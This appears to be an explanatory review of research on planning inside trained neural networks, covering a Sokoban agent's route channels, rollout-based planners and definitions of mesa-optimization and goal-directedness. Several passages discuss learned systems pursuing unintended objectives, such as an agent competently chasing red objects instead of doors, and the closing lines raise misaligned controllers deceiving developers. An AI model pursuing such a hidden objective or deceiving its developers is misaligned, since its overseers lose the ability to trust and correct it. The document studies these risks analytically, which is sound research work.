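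Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan after each tick to see how it formed. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. Some routes ran into an obstacle, and the network replaced them with longer ones or assigned the box to a different target. The researchers liken this to parallel bidirectional search. If each end grows by one square per step, a 12-square route is complete after six steps, instead of the 12 it would take from one end.

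The evidence that the network evaluates its routes consists of individual examples, but the evidence that it plans gradually is more systematic. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans matched its later moves increasingly well. They also tested the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could decode its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given extra computation time.

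### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels where the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state at the squares of the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move at the start of that route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, along with the rates for edits of similar size in random directions.

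| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, probably because there were only two routes, so disrupting the short one could push the agent onto the long one. Edits using the probe's directions worked far more often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, including in squares they had not edited.

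These levels were hand-made and fairly simple. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test at about 24,000 moments in difficult levels, and they adjusted the size of each edit. If h is the hidden state and p is the probe's direction for a move, the probe's score for that move is p·h. Adding p always raises the score by ‖p‖², however high it already is. They instead used the smallest edit that raises the score to a chosen level α:

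h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) max(0, α − p·h)

If the score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds 25. The edit also sets the scores for the other directions to zero.

The edits redirected a box in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a position from which it could not reach a target. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. For the agent's own moves, the same two rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network's behaviour therefore depends most on its plan for the boxes.

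When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it instead. This suggests that it keeps revising its plan during play.

### Pausing to compute

The DRC network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They argue that the network has learned to use the cycles to gain time for more computation.

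The probe results support this explanation. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at similar times outside cycles. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, versus 0.60 outside them, so the network was improving a plan that was worse than usual.

Interventions support it too. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of levels. They also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more standing still replaced walking, while the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same.

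Without extra thinking time, the network tends to act too early on levels where the first push matters. On levels it solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them.

### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went beyond probes and read much of the planning process from the network's weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across all the squares. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels are "path channels", which hold intended moves. For example, a high value in a "box down" channel at some square means that a box reaching that square will be pushed down.

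To test this classification, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels erased.

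Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best rate with probes. Editing the channels that hold the agent's own moves redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers suggest that the probes mixed the path channels with others that only correlated with them.

The network builds a route in four steps:

1. **Starting.** Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels on nearby squares.
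2. **Extending.** Small grids of weights, the plan-extension kernels, copy an activation to the next square along the route. Some kernels work forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns.
3. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which keep the route from growing through them.
4. **Competing.** Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

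In a simplified example, a box in a corridor is on square 1 and its target is on square 5, so the agent must push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first activates "box right" on square 1 and on square 4, next to the target. It then completes the route by extending it one square from each end, which fills squares 2 and 3. The kernel can extend the route because its weights encode that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues therefore describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model.

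The network must also turn the boxes' routes into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" plan into an "agent down" channel, shifted one square up. Other channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square. Editing these next-action channels controlled the next move in about 99% of cases.

### Dead ends and competing routes

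The extension kernels also handle dead ends. If the corridor has a wall on square 4, a box on square 3 can't be pushed right, so the wall creates a negative value at square 3. The kernels pass this value back to square 2 and then to square 1, just as they would a positive one. This weakens "box right" at the box, and another direction can replace it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues followed this process on a 20 × 20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a fork and went straight on, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turning ones. It later turned at one wall and hit a second. Negative values then spread back towards the fork, and the other branch, which led to the solution, became active. When the researchers forced the values near the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and produced a route through the wall.

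They repeated this test on 512 levels, at points where part of a plan had weakened sharply next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store moves within about ten steps. The lower rate is unsurprising because negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

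Routes compete mainly in these short-term channels. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the hidden state at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained active. The long-term channels don't have this competition, so the network can plan to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

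The mechanism also explains some failures on large boards. Routes fade as they grow, and the network trained only on small boards. It could solve simple zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 kept the routes active for longer, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. Four other networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels.

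The account is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change the plan.

### Does this process count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search explicitly. They found no sign that it represents several plans at once or assigns a value to each plan. The thinking time the network needed on a level also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine on that level.

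The later analysis of the weights fills the first gap by showing competing routes in the hidden state and the connections that select between them. It is less clear whether the network selects routes by value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues suggest that activation strength works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation.

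However, this strength does not measure how good a route is. In one experiment, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the hidden state, one 13 moves long and the other seven. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces reward. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally finds short routes because they take less time to connect, and it does not appear to compare route lengths.

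The process therefore generates alternatives, tests them against some of the game's rules and selects one, but it does not rank complete plans by their expected reward. This reasonably counts as a search with a crude selection rule. Whether the network is also a mesa-optimizer depends on whether its activations represent an objective.

### Why Sokoban is not a full test of meta-learning

The DRC network is not meta-trained in the full sense, because it has no unknown reward to discover or hidden task to identify. It trained on 900,000 levels of one game, in which the rules never changed and the boxes and targets were always visible. With more thinking time, it improves by computing more from the same information, whereas a meta-trained agent improves during a task because it has gathered more information.

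It does show that model-free training can produce something like search without a built-in planner. But the architecture makes this easier than it would be for most meta-trained agents. Every square of the board has its own place in the hidden state, and a kernel can represent a push by shifting a number to the neighbouring place. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped layers with ordinary LSTM layers, similar to those in the early meta-trained agents, the solve rate dropped from 99% to 74%.

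In an unfamiliar environment, a network may also have to learn which states are adjacent before it can extend a route. Fang and Rajan's maze transformer had to learn this, and it did not retrieve a path when it chose a move.

### An agent that learns when to plan

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, studied an agent that learns new tasks and also plans. Each task was a 4 × 4 maze with a new arrangement of walls and a hidden reward. The agent could see the walls and its own location. It had 20 seconds of simulated time to reach the reward as often as possible. Each time it did, it was moved to a random square while the reward stayed in place. The agent had 100 recurrent units and trained on eight million episodes. The researchers then froze its weights.

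At each step, the agent could move or imagine a sequence of moves, called a rollout:

1. The agent takes its best guess at the goal's location.
2. It samples an imagined move from its own policy and predicts the resulting location.
3. It repeats this up to eight times, or until it imagines reaching the goal.
4. The network receives the imagined moves as input, along with whether they reached the goal.

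A real move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout took 120, so a rollout saved time overall only if it spared the agent more than 0.3 moves on average. Jensen and colleagues built in the rollout procedure, but the agent had to learn to predict the results of its moves, decide when to run a rollout, and use the result.

The trained agent chose a rollout on about 30% of steps, most often far from the goal and at the start of a new route. When the researchers prevented rollouts, it collected fewer rewards. It also collected fewer when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so it had learned to use them when they helped.

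To test how a rollout affected the next move, the researchers started the agent from a given state and sampled rollouts until one reached the goal and one did not. The agent became more likely to take the first imagined move after the successful rollout and less likely after the unsuccessful one. Its history was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the rollout. Because the weights were fixed, the policy changed only through the hidden state.

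This process generates plans, evaluates them and favours those that succeed, so it comes close to the definition of search. But the designers provided the search procedure, so this does not show that meta-training produces one.

Another control in the same study suggests that the meta-trained recurrent network does little planning of its own between rollouts. The researchers forced the agent to run up to 15 rollouts before it returned to the goal, and its routes became shorter with each additional one. When they blocked the rollouts' results from reaching the network, the extra steps helped much less. The DRC network, by contrast, improved when given only more time. However, the meta-trained network had trained with rollouts available, so it had little need to develop an internal search. A version trained without rollouts, but with the option to wait, would be a better test.

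### Learning what to simulate

Jensen and colleagues' agent controls when it plans, but each rollout follows its current policy. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, let a meta-trained recurrent agent also control what it examines. In their planning task, the agent faced a new branching graph on every trial and had to find a path with a high total reward. Before moving, it could query a state for a small penalty, and a supplied world model then returned the state's reward and connections.

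The agent preferred to query unexplored states at the end of paths with high total rewards so far. This resembles best-first search, a standard algorithm that always expands the most promising path. The match was imperfect because the agent queried some states near the start more than once, which a search with perfect memory would never do.

The researchers had built in part of this structure. The agent had to finish planning before it moved, and it could not query a state before querying the one that led to it. These rules force the search to run forwards from the starting state. The agent must have learned which open path to follow and when to stop, because the rules do not determine either.

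Chen, Callaway and colleagues also examined how the agent used each answer. In standard planning, a state's value depends on the best state that follows it. If one branch from a state leads to 3 points and a newly examined branch leads to 5, the state's value should rise by 2. If the new branch leads to only 1 point, the value should stay the same. Similarly, the agent's score for moving to a state rose mainly when the newly revealed reward was higher than that of the alternative branch.

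The agent's updates left out one part of the rule. When both branches turned out to be poor, a full calculation would lower the value of the state before them, but the agent's score for that state did not fall. The agent passed good results back to earlier states, but not poor ones. This omission had little effect on its behaviour. The researchers measured the updates in the scores that the network gives to its possible moves and did not edit the hidden state, so they know how each query changed the agent's preferences but not which internal variables produced the change.

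## Does any of these mechanisms amount to internal optimization toward an objective?

No mechanism found in these networks clearly amounts to internal optimization in the strict sense, which requires a network to search through options and score them against an internally represented objective. The Sokoban network comes closest because it generates competing routes and selects among them, but no one has found an objective inside it that can be changed separately from the rest of its planning. Several of the mechanisms qualify under looser definitions.

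### The strict definition

Hubinger et al. (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

Training a network by gradient descent meets this definition of optimization because it searches through possible weights and scores them by a loss or a reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own options is its mesa-objective. For a meta-trained agent, the base optimizer is the outer loop.

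Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, so good results alone do not show that it is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but most of them do not optimize anything themselves.

The distinction matters most when conditions differ from those in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns rewards for reaching doors, in training mazes where every door is red. It could learn the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and it would behave the same way in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

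They also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the objective an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. Every system has a behavioural objective, even if it is only to do whatever that system does. An agent that earns the highest possible reward therefore has reward as a behavioural objective, but it may have no mesa-objective.

Finally, they distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the training task is itself optimization. A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm is a learned optimizer if it succeeds, but they are concerned with cases where training finds an optimizer because optimization happens to help with some other task.

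### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best, so only its final output matters. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries changes to a candidate solution, is an example. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer and cannot go back and try a different flight path.

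Search and control often occur together. A chess program controls a real game, in which every move counts, by searching through imagined ones. But control does not need search. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it strays from the setting, and a guided missile may calculate its course from a formula. Demski points out that even if the missile tracks its target with a simple model of the world, it has no goal in the strict sense because it never compares alternatives.

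By this account, a bandit is a control problem because the agent keeps the reward or loss from every pull, including exploratory ones. An agent that solves a bandit well is therefore a good controller, whether or not it selects among options internally.

### Gradient steps as optimization

A looser use of the term spread through research on transformers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, call a trained transformer a mesa-optimizer if its forward pass reduces a loss by gradient steps. Their networks learned to predict the next observation in sequences from simulated physical systems. The hypothesis is that the network fits a small model Φ to the observations so far, by reducing

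L(Φ) = ½ Σₜ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

where sₜ is the observation at time t. They proved that one linear-attention layer can take one gradient step on this loss.

For example, suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and Φ is a single number that starts at 0. The gradient of the loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 raises Φ to 1. The prediction after 4 is then 1 × 4 = 4. Attention can compute the same prediction without storing Φ. It multiplies each past observation by the current one, uses each product to weight the observation that came next, and scales the sum by the step size. This gives 0.1 × (1 × 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 × 4) = 4. Further steps would bring Φ closer to 2, which gives the correct prediction of 8.

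This construction requires each token to contain two consecutive observations. When von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers on one observation per token, the networks learned to combine consecutive observations. A linear probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. A network that learns to predict can therefore assemble its own transitions, whereas the prompt supplied them in the value estimation experiments.

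*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on how the sequences start, training leads a one-layer linear transformer to take one such step. Recovering the true distribution of the data requires a stronger condition, so a "mesa-optimizer" in this sense can be poor at its task.

This usage may be consistent with the strict definition, since Hubinger and colleagues also count gradient descent as search. But gradient descent on L adjusts a single candidate and doesn't need to compute that candidate's score. L also measures how well a model fits past data, so a network could minimize it without trying to bring about anything in its environment.

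### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

A different approach ignores the network's internals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. They compare two predictions of the system's choices. One is a random guess. The other assumes that the system pursues a utility function U with a level of competence β, so that in a single decision

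π(a | s) ∝ exp(β E[U | a, s])

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the average gain in log-probability from using the second prediction, with β chosen to fit best.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts this rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

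The same calculation works for Alver and Precup's bandit, in which one lever always gives a point and the other never does. A perfect agent guesses on its first pull and is fully predictable on the next nine, so it scores 9 × 0.69, or about 6.2. It gets this score whether it follows the rule "repeat a lever that gave a point, otherwise switch" or predicts each lever's reward and compares them. An agent that identifies the losing lever and then always pulls it also scores 6.2, because MEG treats minimising a utility function like maximising it.

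MEG also depends on which goal the observer tests for. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. The value-estimating transformers from the temporal-difference (TD) experiments could not affect the rewards in their record, so they score zero for earning reward. Their score for making accurate estimates could still be high.

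*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure on conceptual and technical grounds and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds problems with reading goals from a network's internal states, because researchers would have to probe for objectives they have not specified.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It decodes a map of a grid world from the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and checks whether the model's moves make sense given that map. This separates failures caused by mistaken beliefs about where things are from failures caused by a lack of goal-directedness, but the map does not show how the model uses a goal to choose a move.

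### Four tests

The strict definition can be turned into four tests of a network's internal workings:

1. Does the network represent several candidates, such as actions, plans or policies, either at once or one after another?
2. Does it compute a score for how well each candidate meets an objective?
3. Does this score determine which candidate the network selects?
4. Can an experimenter change the objective while leaving the rest of the network's knowledge and machinery intact?

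To meet the second test, a score has to measure something about the option, such as the reward it is likely to bring, and not merely how strongly the network favours it. Almost every policy network outputs one number per action and usually picks the action with the highest number. If these numbers counted as scores, every image classifier would be an optimizer too.

The fourth test is a practical way to check for an explicit objective, as the two-step task shows. After an unusual transition to the blue place and a reward there, an agent that looks ahead values going right at 0.66 and going left at 0.34. If an experimenter edits the agent so that a reward in the blue place is worth only a tenth as much, the value of going right falls to 0.11 and the value of going left to 0.16, so the agent goes left. An agent with the habit "go right whenever blue is probably rich" has no reward value to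 edit, so it still goes right. The experimenter would have to rewrite the habit itself to change that agent's behaviour.

| Mechanism | Several candidates? | Score for an objective? | Does the score select? | Separate objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking in bandits | Possible tasks, but not clearly possible plans | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| TD value estimation | No, one set of estimates that each layer revises | Scores states by expected reward | No, the network makes no choice | Rewards come from the prompt |
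| SARSA and actor-critic updates | Yes, actions | Yes | Only together with an outside program | Rewards come from the prompt |
| Cached maze routes | One tagged route | Not found | Not shown | Not tested |
| Sokoban plans | Yes, competing routes | Partly, through activation strength | Yes | Not shown |

### Optimal choices without optimization

An agent can follow a Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition maximises expected reward, without maximising anything internally. In the bandit with two pulls, when the known lever pays 55% of the time, the whole policy fits into three rules: pull the unknown lever first, pull it again after a win, and switch after a loss. A network that stores these rules behaves optimally without comparing expected rewards. The comparison, 1.108 against 1.10, affects only the outer loop's selection of the rules.

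The difference would appear if the known lever's payout rose to 60% and the network received this information. Pulling the known lever twice would then earn 1.20 on average, compared with about 1.13 for trying the unknown one first. An agent that calculates expected rewards could switch to the better policy, but the three rules would not change.

A lookup table is less plausible for longer bandit tasks. In a two-lever bandit with 100 pulls, the agent can face about 4.4 million different combinations of win and loss counts. The network of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had 48 recurrent units and only around 10,000 weights, so it must have compressed the table into a shorter rule. That rule need not involve search, since a smooth function fitted to the counts could produce nearly the same choices.

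Alternatively, the rule could score each option. A network that computed a Gittins index for each lever and pulled the lever with the higher index would arguably pass the first three tests, although it would search over only two options. Trained networks match the choices of a Gittins agent, but this doesn't show whether they score the options.

Hubinger and colleagues described the agents built by Duan and colleagues and by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues as the closest existing research had come to mesa-optimizers. In a 2020 discussion of the post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such results were close to zero evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. Any good bandit policy must depend on past rewards, so successful training will produce one that does. Hubinger agreed that the results were not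 new evidence of mesa-optimization, because they did not concern the networks' internal structure.

An agent can search a maze for the exit by moving through it, without searching through plans. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will find the exit of any maze without loops, and never has to imagine a route. Fang and Rajan's transformer, which seems to choose its moves by the angle to the goal, may also navigate without comparing routes. The post's author found it hard to imagine how one of Duan and colleagues' agents could quickly and reliably find the exits of unfamiliar mazes without something that deserves to be called search, but that success alone doesn't show that the agent searches through plans.

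### Why TD learning is generally not gradient descent

TD learning does not generally meet the looser standard, which requires gradient steps on a loss. Each layer of the trained transformers corrects an error, but TD updates generally do not follow the gradient of any function, as can be proved with only three states.

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1. The network has a separate value for each state, and the record contains one move from each. Apart from the step size, batch TD changes the three values by

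g₁ = (R₁ + γv₂ − v₁) / 3

g₂ = (R₂ + γv₃ − v₂) / 3

g₃ = (R₃ + γv₁ − v₃) / 3

If these were the slopes of some function F, then g₁ would be ∂F/∂v₁ and g₂ would be ∂F/∂v₂. The order in which we take second derivatives of a smooth function makes no difference, so ∂g₁/∂v₂ would have to equal ∂g₂/∂v₁. But the first is γ/3, because the update for state 1 uses the value of state 2, and the second is 0, because the update for state 2 does not use the value of state 1. The full matrix of derivatives is

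⅓ × [−1 γ 0; 0 −1 γ; γ 0 −1]

It is not symmetric for any γ above 0, so F cannot exist. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives the same argument for linear TD in general. The average update is a matrix times the distance from the final solution, and the update cannot be a gradient if this matrix is not symmetric.

Reversible policies are an important exception. A policy is reversible if, in the long run, the agent moves from any state s to any state s′ as often as it moves from s′ to s. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proved that for these policies the average TD update follows the gradient of a weighted sum of two errors. The squared error in the values has weight 1 − γ, and the squared error in the differences between the values of successive states has weight γ.

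Every process with two states is reversible in the long run, because each move from A to B requires a move back before the next one. In the earlier example with states A and B and γ = 0.5, TD therefore is gradient descent. If e is the error in each estimate, the function is

¼(e_A − e_B)² + ¼(e_A² + e_B²)

It starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.17 after the first layer and 0.04 after the second.

Reversibility is a demanding condition because the agent must be able to undo every move. Random walks on a network of two-way streets satisfy it, but *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (2023) notes that policies are almost never reversible in practice. Boyan's chain, on which transformers learned TD, is not reversible because the agent cannot step back.

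Liu and Olshevsky found that TD nevertheless has a close relation to gradient descent. Its average update is what they call a gradient splitting. It can point in a different direction from the gradient of a certain error function, but it makes the same progress towards the solution. In the three-state cycle, suppose γ = 0.9 and only the value of state 1 is wrong, by being 1 too high. Leaving out the step size, the two methods change the values as follows:

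| Method | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD | −0.33 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Gradient descent on the related function | −0.33 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Both methods lower the overestimated value by the same amount. TD passes the error only to state 3, which leads to state 1, while gradient descent spreads it over both neighbours. With small steps, the TD estimates therefore spiral towards the solution instead of moving straight downhill.

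This explains why TD works and shows that, in one sense, TD reduces an error. If that were enough for optimization, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl would be an optimizer, because almost any process that converges to an answer reduces some measure of its distance from that answer.

The gradient standard also gives odd results for the value-estimating networks. A one-layer network would qualify because it takes a step of ordinary regression on the rewards, which is a true gradient step, but a deeper network that uses one estimate to correct another would not, although it is the better learner. The residual gradient method would also qualify, because it follows the gradient of the squared TD error, but training never produced it.

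Under the strict definition, how the network uses its estimates matters more than the details of the update. A planner could use the estimates to choose where to go, but the value-estimating networks only output them.

### When the objective comes from outside

The networks that compute SARSA and actor-critic updates are closer to choosing, because their estimates determine how an agent acts. An experimenter can also easily change their objective by reversing the sign of every reward in the prompt. The same weights then compute updates that steer the agent away from what was previously rewarded. The actor-critic update resembles gradient ascent on reward, because the actor's average update follows the gradient of the expected return when the critic's values are accurate.

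Two things count against calling these networks mesa-optimizers. First, the surrounding program, not the network, selects the actions. The network and program together may well be an optimizer, but people wrote the part that selects. Second, the experimenters trained the networks to imitate the updates, so this is a case of meta-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "mesa-objective" for a criterion that training finds and no programmer specifies directly.

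The recurrent bandit agents raise a related problem because they too receive the reward as an input. If an experimenter swapped the signals for winning and losing, a trained agent would probably learn to prefer the lever that loses. For the network, the swap is equivalent to facing a different bandit, although one could also describe it as changing the agent's objective. The weights stay fixed, and with them a tendency to return to levers that were followed by large reward inputs. This tendency could be a stored objective or just part of the rule that maps histories to actions, and we cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

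### Routes in mazes and in Sokoban

Fang and Rajan's maze transformer does part of what a planner does when it tags the route to the reward in its memory. In a tree, however, tagging the route doesn't require scoring alternatives. Every state except the root has exactly one parent, so a network that starts at the reward and follows the parents back to the root will find the only route between them.

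In open grids, the same network seems to work like a guided missile. It compares a few possible moves with one angle, which is hardly a search through plans. An experimenter might be able to redirect the agent by editing the goal's position in the activations, but this would change where the network locates the reward, not its objective of reaching it.

The evidence for search is much better in Sokoban. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. They point to its plans, its learned transition model and the competition between directions, which they describe as "sort of a value function". There is direct causal evidence for the role of this competition, because the network no longer settled on one plan when they removed it.

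The case for internal optimization is weakest on the score, because the activation strengths do not measure the reward of the completed plan. The game gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, takes it away if the box comes off, gives 10 for solving the level, and subtracts 0.1 for every step. In the test with two unfinished routes, the network chose the one that was six moves longer, which reduces the reward by at least 0.6 points.

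This does not settle the matter, because a mesa-objective can differ from the reward used in training. The network might be an optimizer whose objective is closer to "connect each box to a target as soon as possible". But that description could equally summarise how routes grow and inhibit one another, even if the network uses no objective. If the network has an objective, it is most likely in the weights that make targets into places where routes begin or end. Researchers have redirected individual routes by editing activations, but this changes the plan, not its purpose. They have not shown that changing only those weights would make the same planning machinery serve a different purpose.

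### Is an explicit objective too much to ask?

Demski objects that the strict definition leaves out systems that pursue goals very effectively. Plants, for example, achieve complicated things in complicated environments, although nothing in them seems to represent a target explicitly. He thinks a system becomes agent-like at some point before it contains a search. A participant in the 2020 discussion similarly argued that a network built from control mechanisms might approximate search well, just as simple linear estimates can closely approximate the exact solutions that calculus gives to some problems. A system that cannot do calculus may therefore still give good answers.

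Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this. They ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The objection has some merit for meta-trained agents. Unlike a bottle cap, they do well on tasks they have never seen and accept short-term losses for later gains, as in the eleven-lever bandit. Someone who only needs to predict such an agent's behavior on tasks like those in training can reasonably treat it as pursuing reward, whatever happens inside it.

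The main reason to keep the strict definition is that it helps predict how an agent will behave on tasks unlike those in training. An agent that computes its actions from an objective and a model of the world should keep pursuing that objective wherever its model remains accurate. There is no such reason to expect this of an agent that has learned effective responses. For example, the recurrent agent appeared to pursue reward within its range of training tasks, but it could not make its simulated ant run backwards, which was outside that range.

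Transfer to new tasks is evidence about how general a mechanism is, but search is only one way to achieve generality. A thermostat works in houses its designers never saw, although it does no search. Search also doesn't guarantee transfer. A planner with a poor model fails in new places, and the Sokoban network searches, but on large boards its routes fade before they connect.

The two kinds of system may also fail differently. Demski suggests that a powerful controller without internal search could become severely misaligned, but not by explicitly planning to deceive its developers. He adds that people do not yet understand such systems well enough to be confident of this.
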